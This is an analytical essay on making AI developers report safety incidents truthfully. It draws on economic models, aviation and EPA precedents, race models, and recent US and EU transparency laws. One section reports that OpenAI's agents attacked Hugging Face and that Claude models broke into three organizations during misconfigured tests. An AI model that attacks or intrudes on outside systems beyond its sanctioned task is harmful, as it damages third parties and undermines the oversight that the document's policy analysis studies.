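### Protecting the developer that reports

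Lawmakers can make reporting a safety problem less damaging to developers. They can keep reports confidential so that developers don't lose customers, and stop prosecutors and victims from using reports as evidence. They can also require the regulator to accept a repair that meets a set standard instead of withdrawing the product. Such a statute gives the regulator the commitment it otherwise lacks, by preventing it from changing its response after a developer reports.

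A separate body could instead collect the reports and remove the companies' names before the regulator sees them. The regulator then learns what is going wrong across the industry but cannot punish a particular company for reporting a problem. It also cannot order that company to fix the problem, so this works better for near misses than for a system that is still causing harm.

All these protections can shield wrongdoing. Customers may keep using a system they would have avoided had they known about its incidents, and victims may lack the evidence they need to sue. Complete immunity also weakens deterrence, unlike the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Suppose a $3m safeguard would reduce the chance of an incident by 40 percentage points. If each incident costs the developer an average of $10m in penalties, the safeguard saves it $4m and is worth buying. If the developer can avoid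 all penalties by confessing, the safeguard saves it nothing.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by excluding deliberate violations and serious accidents from the protection. They can also protect only the report itself and leave victims free to sue with evidence from other sources. But each exclusion gives developers a reason to hide the incidents it covers, which are often the ones the regulator most needs to know about.

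### Pilots and polluters

Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

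The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself. It handed the task to NASA in 1976 because people were more likely to trust an agency that could not suspend their licenses. NASA now receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests that many people will admit mistakes when they have this protection.

The number of reports does not show how many incidents go unreported or how many accidents the system has prevented. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, credit the systematic collection and analysis of aviation incidents with drastically reducing accidents. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

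Confidential reporting is also harder for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign usually has little to lose once the penalty is waived, and has a personal interest in avoiding a crash, while an AI company that reports a problem may lose a valuable product. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a technical description of an incident may be enough to identify the company.

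In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that governments make disclosure of severe AI incidents compulsory, and that the American standards agency NIST run a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on the aviation system. Many of them work in insurance, an industry that would benefit from the data, but treating severe incidents separately makes sense. Developers have the most reason to hide these incidents, so a voluntary system is least likely to capture them.

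Existing public incident databases give developers little reason to report. Agarwal and Nene examined two of the main ones, which held 905 and 657 entries in May 2024. Reporting to both was voluntary, and neither offered an incentive. In the smaller database, four named people had submitted about half the entries, and newspapers and technology magazines were the leading sources. Such databases can record incidents that have already become public, but they are unlikely to reveal what happens inside a company.

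Environmental regulation offers better evidence on how companies respond to leniency. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. The agency can still recover the money these companies saved by breaking the law.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed also made facilities more likely to report. Both findings fit Kaplow and Shavell's rule, in which confession depends on both the penalty for confessing and the expected penalty for staying silent.

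In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had reported themselves, and that these facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The ratchet effect would predict closer scrutiny after a report, so regulators can apparently avoid this effect in some circumstances. But companies chose whether to report, and those that did may already have been planning to improve.

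The policy was less successful at uncovering serious violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared self-reported violations with those the agency found itself. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions, as the earlier formula predicts. A company can correct its paperwork cheaply and keep operating, so a reduced fine is enough to make confession worthwhile. The same discount gives little reason to confess to a company that would have to shut down a profitable plant.

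### Two disclosures in July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11–13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the report in late August, at the same time as METR and Redwood Research published theirs.

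The victim had therefore made the attack public before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Staying silent would then have been risky, because outsiders knew about the attack and had reason to look for the culprit. With the $50m fine and $100m product from the earlier example, confessing becomes worthwhile once the probability of detection reaches two-thirds, which is plausible when the victim is already investigating.

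On July 30, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hugging Face's announcement may have led Anthropic to check its own tests, or to think that others would soon discover the breaches, but the dates alone are not enough to establish either explanation.

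The gap between April and July also has two possible explanations. If Anthropic knew about the breaches in April, it waited about three months to disclose them, and stronger incentives to report might have helped. If it found them only in July, the problem was poor monitoring, and a lower penalty for self-reporting would have made no difference until the company discovered the breaches.

Two cases cannot show what share of incidents developers disclose, because concealed incidents aren't counted. Both cases also involved outside organizations that could have discovered the intrusion on their own. Developers may be much less willing to report incidents that stay inside the company.

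## Competition between developers

A developer that admits a problem loses more if a rival is ready to take its customers. Rivals also affect what a regulator can learn, because they know things about one another and want the regulator to make different decisions. Because rivals read what a developer publishes, disclosure may also change how fast they work and how many precautions they take.

### What a refusal gives a rival

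In the running example, a high-risk developer gains $100m by passing its system off as low-risk. Suppose it also earns $100m from an older product whose customers will switch to a rival if the regulator refuses the new system. An honest report now costs the developer both sums, so the gain from lying doubles to $200m. With a $100m fine, the detection probability needed to keep it honest rises from 50% to 200/(200 + 100), or about 67%. Audits that catch 60% of false reports were enough before if the regulator audited 83% of reports, but are now too weak even if it audits every report. The regulator would have to double the fine to bring the required detection probability back to 50%.

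Competition also makes liability a weaker deterrent. If holding back a high-risk system also means losing the older market, liability deters only developers with more than about $6.7bn in assets, compared with $3.3bn if they would keep that market.

Competition can also reduce the gain from lying. If a rival already sells a similar system, approval may be worth only $60m, and a detection probability of 37.5% is enough to deter lying. The gain depends on the difference between a developer's earnings after approval and after refusal, and competition can change both.

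A rival also makes delay more expensive. In the earlier example of a staged review, a low-risk developer earned $85m by going through the review and $40m from a restricted release. If a rival took another $50m of its sales during the review, it would earn only $35m from the review and would choose the restricted release, as high-risk developers do. The regulator could then no longer tell them apart. The regulator can avoid this by putting rivals through the same review so that nobody gets a head start, but it can't do so with developers outside its jurisdiction.

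### Why more firms can mean less advice

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) describes conditions under which a regulator learns less when it has more developers to consult.

In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, holds the whole market under the existing rules. The other firms, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves. The firms know the quality of the product each would make with the technology, while the regulator knows only how likely each quality is. After approval, the firm with the best product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that product's quality. The regulator also wants high quality and doesn't care who supplies it, but it suffers an extra loss if the winning product's quality falls below a danger threshold. Before the decision, each firm can say nothing or make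 a cheap-talk recommendation for approval or refusal.

The incumbent recommends approval only if its own new product would win the market and would be better than its current one. The regulator can trust that advice because it never leads to a worse product. An entrant earns nothing unless it wins, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, even with a dangerous product, and its support contains no information about quality.

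The incumbent opposes good innovations that would give the market to another firm, and this happens more often as the number of entrants grows. Suppose each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the incumbent's current one, and the regulator is so averse to harm that it approves only on the incumbent's advice. With *n* firms, the chance that at least one new product is an improvement is 1 − 0.5^*n*. The incumbent has the best product in 1/*n* of those cases, so the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5^*n*)/*n*.

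| Number of firms | Chance that at least one new product is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

Callander and Li prove that if the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the probability of approval tends to zero as the number of firms grows, even though the expected quality of the best product rises without limit. Such a regulator would do better to give the incumbent a permanent monopoly.

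A less cautious regulator approves by default once there are enough firms, because the best of many products is probably good. It then sometimes approves products that are worse than the current one. It refuses only if the incumbent objects and no entrant recommends approval, which shows that the incumbent itself would win with a worse product. With five firms in the example, all five new products are worse than the current one about 3% of the time. The regulator finds this out in only a fifth of those cases. In the rest, an entrant with an inferior product recommends approval and the regulator grants it.

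### Delayed competition, open competition and takeovers

Callander and Li study three ways to get more information from the firms. The first is to protect the incumbent from competition for a limited time after approval. Suppose the incumbent earns $10m a year now and would earn $15m a year from the new technology until an entrant displaced it. If it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, it recommends approval only if it gets at least 11 years of protection. If the new technology would earn it $30m a year, four years are enough. The regulator doesn't know these figures, so it has to balance the chance of persuading the incumbent against the harm from delaying competition. In the model, when the regulator can only approve or refuse, the best protection period is always longer than zero but never permanent.

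The regulator can also let entrants compete under the existing rules, then listen to whichever firm wins. This competition doesn't increase the number of firms the regulator can trust, because only the current winner has something to lose from a bad innovation. The approach works best when a firm that does well under the existing rules is likely to do well with the new technology.

The third remedy is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. The merged firm has both the product and the regulator's trust, so the best product always reaches the market. But because the entrant can't win approval alone, it has to accept any price the incumbent offers, and in the model that price is zero. Callander and Li acknowledge that entrants would then have no reason to innovate.

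Temporary protection and takeovers both favor the company that already dominates the market, so a regulator should be sure the problem exists before allowing either. Callander and Li offer FM radio as an example. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM radio, argued that FM signals would interfere with existing broadcasts and with television. The American regulator restricted FM, and the public went without the better technology for well over a decade. The case fits the model, but RCA may simply have had enough power to get the decision it wanted.

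The model depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. It assumes that the regulator has no evidence it can check, exchanges no payments with the firms, and cannot commit to a rule, and that the market is winner-take-all. If several companies instead profit from the existing rules, more of them are credible, although each bases its advice on its own position.

In the model, the incumbent's advice is trustworthy only because dangerous products are also unprofitable. In the running example, however, a high-risk system earns its developer as much as a low-risk one, so an established AI company would recommend approval of its own dangerous system, just as an entrant would.

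Callander and Li also choose one equilibrium among many. With three or more firms, there is another in which all of them recommend whatever is best for society, and the regulator ignores any single firm that disagrees with the rest. Callander and Li set this one aside because it requires firms with nothing at stake to lobby for other firms' benefit, and they think such firms would stay out. A law requiring every developer to answer would prevent that, but a developer with nothing at stake, while having no reason to lie, would have no particular reason to tell the truth either.

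### Rivals that can prove each other wrong

Developers can learn much more about each other's products than a regulator can, and they may be able to prove what they learn. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties who can supply verifiable information brings out all the relevant facts. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because it can draw the right conclusion from silence, as in unraveling. With a less capable decision-maker, competition is not enough in general, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

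Suppose a naive regulator approves any system unless somebody shows it a log proving high risk. The developer of a high-risk system withholds its log, and the regulator approves the system. But if a rival has run the same test, holds a log that outsiders can reproduce, and would gain $30m in sales from a refusal, the rival hands over its log. Each relevant fact helps one of the two companies, so that company will reveal it, and the regulator doesn't have to infer anything from a company's silence.

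For this to work with AI, rivals need access to the system. They can test a product on the market through the same interface as customers, but they can't test a system that its developer uses only internally or hasn't yet released. A regulator could ask developers to give rivals access before release, but developers would resist showing competitors their newest work.

The evidence also has to be hard to distort. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed opponents if misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that people can often misreport at a reasonable cost. A rival could run a test thousands of times and submit only the one alarming result. The accused developer could respond with the complete record if it had kept one.

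Rival developers may share an interest in staying silent about each other's safety problems. They use similar methods, so their systems may share a weakness, and an accusation may lead the regulator to check the accuser as well. Suppose accusing a rival is worth $30m to the accuser, but a check that finds the same weakness in its own system would cost it $100m. The accuser then gains from speaking up only if it puts the chance of having the weakness below 30%. Two companies that hold damaging logs about each other may also prefer to keep quiet, even without an explicit agreement, because each knows that the other can retaliate.

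A regulator doesn't necessarily learn more when more developers have evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that if concealing or falsifying information is costly, then under some conditions each party reveals more when the others do, but if disclosing is costly, each reveals less. A silent developer knows that the regulator suspects it of something worse than the truth, but it expects other people's evidence to correct part of that suspicion, so it has less reason to bear the cost of disclosing. The regulator can therefore end up worse off with more informants. Disclosure is costly when it exposes trade secrets, so a regulator that relies on several developers for evidence has a reason to reduce that cost, for example by keeping the evidence confidential.

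### Checking one report against another

A regulator can use what developers know about each other even if none of them has evidence. If developers use similar methods, a developer that finds its own system dangerous has reason to think its rival's is too. The regulator can make each developer's payment depend on the other's report.

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) identifies the conditions under which a seller whose bidders have information about one another can design an auction that earns as much on average as if the seller knew what every bidder would pay. The seller does this by attaching the right lottery to each bid.

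Suppose two developers have systems like those in the running example. Both systems are low-risk with probability 60%, both are high-risk with probability 20%, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 10%. Each system still has a 70% chance of being low-risk. But a developer with a high-risk system thinks the other system has a 2/3 chance of being high-risk, while a developer with a low-risk system puts that chance at 1/7. The regulator refuses any system whose developer reports high risk. A developer that reports low risk may deploy but must also accept a bet, in which it receives $30m if the other developer reports low risk and pays $180m if the other reports high risk.

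If the other developer is honest, the bet is worth

- (6/7) × 30 − (1/7) × 180 = $0 to a low-risk developer, and
- (1/3) × 30 − (2/3) × 180 = −$110m to a high-risk developer.

A low-risk developer therefore keeps its $100m on average. A high-risk developer that lied would gain $100m from deployment and lose $110m on the bet, so it tells the truth. The regulator learns both developers' types without an audit, test or log. Each developer's system is worth an average of $98m to society, the same as under a fully informed regulator.

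This is consistent with the earlier result that cheap talk can't separate types that all want to deploy. Here the types expect different reports from the other developer, and the bet makes their payoffs depend on what that developer reports.

Under this bet, one low-risk developer in seven has to pay $180m, $80m more than it earns. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits an earlier researcher, Robert, with showing that Crémer and McLean's result fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. The payments also grow quickly as the developers' risks become less closely related. If both systems were high-risk only 10% of the time, with each still high-risk 30% of the time overall, the payments would have to be at least $600m and $1.5bn.

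The regulator must also know what each type believes. Suppose a low-risk developer has heard that its rival is having safety problems, so it also puts the chance of a high-risk rival at 2/3. It would expect to lose $110m on the bet and would not apply. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) traces the original result to an assumption about which sets of beliefs are possible, and shows that the result depends on whether a participant's beliefs about others reveal its own preferences. An AI developer's opinion of a rival may depend on much more than its own test results, because staff move between companies and news spreads.

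Collusion is the bet's most serious weakness. If both developers always report low risk, each deploys and collects $30m, bringing its total to $130m. Neither gains by switching to an honest report of high risk, which earns nothing. This is a second equilibrium, like the one in which two developers deny a shared flaw, and both developers prefer it to the truthful one. They can reach it without a secret agreement. The regulator would pay out $60m and approve everything. Occasional audits with large fines could prevent this, but the bet's main advantage was that it needed no audits.

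*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways for a manager to consult informed people who can spend effort on influencing the manager. It finds that consulting people with opposed interests in public, one after another, is the only method that is efficient, resistant to collusion and as simple as possible. The manager needs neither a mediator nor a prior commitment. Two developers who both want approval for their own systems don't have opposed interests in this sense. A regulator could come closer by hearing from a developer and then from a company that would lose sales if the system were released, or from an organization representing people the system might harm.

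### What rivals learn about the race

A safety report may show how capable a developer's next system is and how soon it will be ready. Rivals may then decide to spend less time on safety to catch up, or stop racing because they are too far behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

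Suppose every team knows every capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − *Δ*. The second team's expected payoff would then be about *s* − *Δ* instead of (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is enmity, so overtaking is worthwhile if *e* × *s* is greater than *Δ*. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is 1 instead, the leader can be completely safe.

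If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk. A disaster then becomes likely only if the winner is weak, which means that all the teams are weak. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Highest possible capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
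|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is the safest case in every row, but no reporting rule can create it because companies run their own tests. A regulator's choice is therefore between the last two columns. Publishing everyone's capability raises the risk in the second and third rows and lowers it in the fourth, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners makes a large difference to who wins. When capabilities are public, having more teams generally raises the risk. In the second row, having five teams instead of two would raise it from 42% to 67%.

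In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, with luck affecting who wins. A parameter called *decisiveness*, *m*, determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. If one state is ahead by 0.2 after safety is subtracted, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20.

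In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high, meaning that small leads decide the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut safety drastically. When decisiveness is high, the added risk in close races can outweigh the reduced risk in uneven ones. When luck matters more, a state gains little by cutting safety, and states that know they are close become more careful much faster than states that don't know each other's capabilities. In the plotted case, the two kinds of information are equally risky when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6.

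Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of how information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed American leaders that they were narrowly behind in space, and they sped up a satellite program they had treated as less urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

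A large gap may also fail to make a race between bitter rivals safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind will hold back a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the state isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap lowered the risk when hostility was low and raised it when hostility was high.

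Unlike the teams in these models, several AI developers can deploy dangerous systems at the same time, so the losers also contribute to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this case. Each side's safety level falls by half if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows any capabilities, provided the safety level was below its maximum to begin with. It falls because each side bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but controls only half of the risk.

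Lowering the stakes may work better than controlling what rivals know. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every developer values donated money at 60% of its own winnings. The effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. The pledge has to bind the winner once it is extremely rich, and it takes effect only if every competitor has signed.

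### A race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. They earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe choices.

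The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

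The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% maximum than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had chosen "Safe" in the previous round, the odds of choosing "Unsafe" were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen "Unsafe" in that round.

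Copying the opponent was often sensible. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum risk, a player whose opponent always plays safe can expect about 59 units from always playing safe and 49 from never playing safe. If the opponent never plays safe, the player can expect about 5 units from always playing safe and 27 from never playing safe.

Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen "Safe", each step further ahead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and only when the researchers also controlled for each player's first choice.

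Players could always see their opponent's previous choice, position and accumulated risk, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this information would have made them play more safely. It also put the risk on the players, whereas an AI accident may mostly hurt outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that more transparency could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behavior. If people copy what they see, the effect depends on what transparency reveals. Players often responded to a safe opponent by playing safely, so publishing good practices might encourage other companies to adopt them, but publishing a leading company's shortcuts might persuade others to take the same ones.

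### Public or confidential reports

A regulator can reduce the danger of a race by collecting reports in confidence. The regulator still learns what it needs for its own decisions, but rivals learn less about each other's progress. Confidentiality may also reduce the gain from lying. If customers leave because they read about a failed test, rather than because the new product is unavailable, a developer that reports the failure privately keeps them. In the earlier example, this would lower the required detection probability from 67% back to 50%.

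The comparison that Crémer and McLean propose also works better when reports are separate and confidential. A developer that could see the other's report before filing its own would know whether a lie would cost it $180m or earn it $30m. Public reports would also make it easier for companies that have agreed to hide a shared problem to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

Rivals can't correct a false claim that they never see. If a developer tells only the regulator that its filter blocks every known attack, a competitor that knows how to get around the filter can't dispute it. Customers also can't draw conclusions from a developer's silence when disclosures are confidential, so the developer has less to gain by proving that its system is safe.

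The two aims conflict less if the law treats different kinds of information differently. A developer could report its capability scores, computing resources and planned release dates to the regulator alone, at least until release, because rivals can use them to judge the state of the race. Publishing claims about safeguards is useful because competitors and researchers can test them once the product is available, and publishing reports of past incidents helps other companies find the same fault. The division is imperfect because some information belongs in both groups. For example, a test showing that a system can carry out a sophisticated cyberattack reveals a danger but also shows rivals how capable the system is.

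The race models don't establish that capability information should always stay private. Whether to keep it private depends on how much a small lead is worth in AI development, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to measure. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether to publish developers' positions, and then follow that rule whatever the reports contained. If it announced positions only when developers were far apart, to discourage a race, developers would soon infer from its silence that the race was close, and they would cut corners as if they had seen the figures.

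## Current transparency laws as reporting mechanisms

California and the European Union have binding transparency rules for the most capable AI models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four require developers to publish some documents and report other information to an agency. They differ in who checks what developers report and in how heavily they penalize false reports.

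### California's SB 53

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500m.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces *catastrophic risk*. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators.

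Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Large developers send OES regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but a late amendment made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident involves an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

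The Act doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or require test logs that outsiders could reproduce. A developer could run the kind of weak test described earlier and still comply if it reported the test accurately. No agency routinely checks the reports, so detection depends on investigations by the Attorney General, outside researchers and employees. If employees whose job is to manage safety risks report a danger or a violation, the Act protects them. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

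A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The penalty for breaking a framework gives developers a reason to promise less in it. Suppose one developer promises to test its system 300 times on each dangerous task but tests it only 100 times, while another promises "appropriate testing" and tests its system ten times on each. The first has broken its framework, but the second may not have, although it knows much less about its system.

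### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, has much the same core requirements as SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, it leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

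New York will also have a dedicated regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers will help pay for its oversight, so the office could have the money and expertise to read reports closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, so the office may also be able to ask for better evidence than the statute specifies.

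Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which generally rely on what developers say about themselves.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini says auditors will examine whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without judging whether those tests were good enough to reveal a dangerous system.

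The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois's law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The law has neither the random assignment nor the central payment used in the Gujarat experiment.

### California's rules for auditors

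In September 2026 California passed two laws that could improve the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations, which will assess AI systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, says the state will set requirements for these organizations' expertise and methods. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

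A registry makes it easier to identify auditors with a bad record, but Gujarat's regulator kept a similar list and auditors there still filed many false readings.

Because SB 813 is voluntary, developers with good results have the most reason to use it. Other developers will follow only if customers treat a missing verification as a bad sign. The law may help honest developers prove that their systems are safe, but it gives a high-risk developer no direct reason to come forward.

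### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. All these developers must keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them using state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

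The EU requires developers to test their models as well as disclose the results. A developer cannot comply by skipping the tests and reporting that it has no results, although it may still have some choice about how thoroughly it tests. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check what the developer reported.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They also agree to use independent external evaluators in most cases. The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm and is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.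 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Under the AI Act, the Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that creates a serious systemic risk. This power gives the Act's transparency rules some of the effect of an approval rule.

### The White House accord

OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* says the document was described as a "statement of principles" under which companies voluntarily adopt "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

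The accord sets no fine for false reports and doesn't require companies to report to a regulator. A company that breaks its promise may suffer politically, especially if it sells to the government, but the accord leaves that to the president. Because others can't enforce the promise, it does little to change what a high-risk developer gains by staying silent.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Main reports and who receives them | Evidence behind them | Who checks | Maximum fine | Power over deployment |
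|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to OES | Developer's own assessments | No routine check; Attorney General can sue | $1m per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar documents; incidents to the Department of Financial Services | Developer's own assessments, subject to future rules | New office and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m for later violations | None |
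| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar documents; incidents to the state emergency agency and Attorney General | Developer's own assessments, plus an audit from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer; Attorney General | $1m, then $3m for later violations | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (auditors) | Voluntary assessments by outside organizations | Depends on the assessment | Verification organizations and registered auditors | No fine for declining an assessment | None |
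| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Documents, model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | State-of-the-art testing; outside evaluators in most cases under the Code | AI Office, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
| White House accord | Internal controls; no duty to report to a regulator | Set by each company | Auditor hired by the company | None | None |

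### Whether the fines are large enough

In the running example, the gain from lying, *G*, is $100m. If the regulator can stop the deployment when it discovers the lie, the detection probability needed to deter lying with a fine of *F* is at least *G*/(*G* + *F*). With a $1m fine, this is 100/101, or about 99%. For a company with a turnover of $40bn, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2bn, and the required probability is 100/1,300, or about 8%.

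The 99% figure understates the detection probability that the American state laws would need, because it assumes that the state can stop the deployment, and none of the three laws gives a regulator that power. If the developer can pay the fine and keep selling, the detection probability has to be at least *G*/*F*. With a $1m fine, even certain detection would leave the developer $99m better off for having lied.

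| Total fine | Detection needed if the developer loses its $100m gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1m (one violation) | 99% | No rate is high enough |
| $3m (one later violation in New York or Illinois) | 97% | No rate is high enough |
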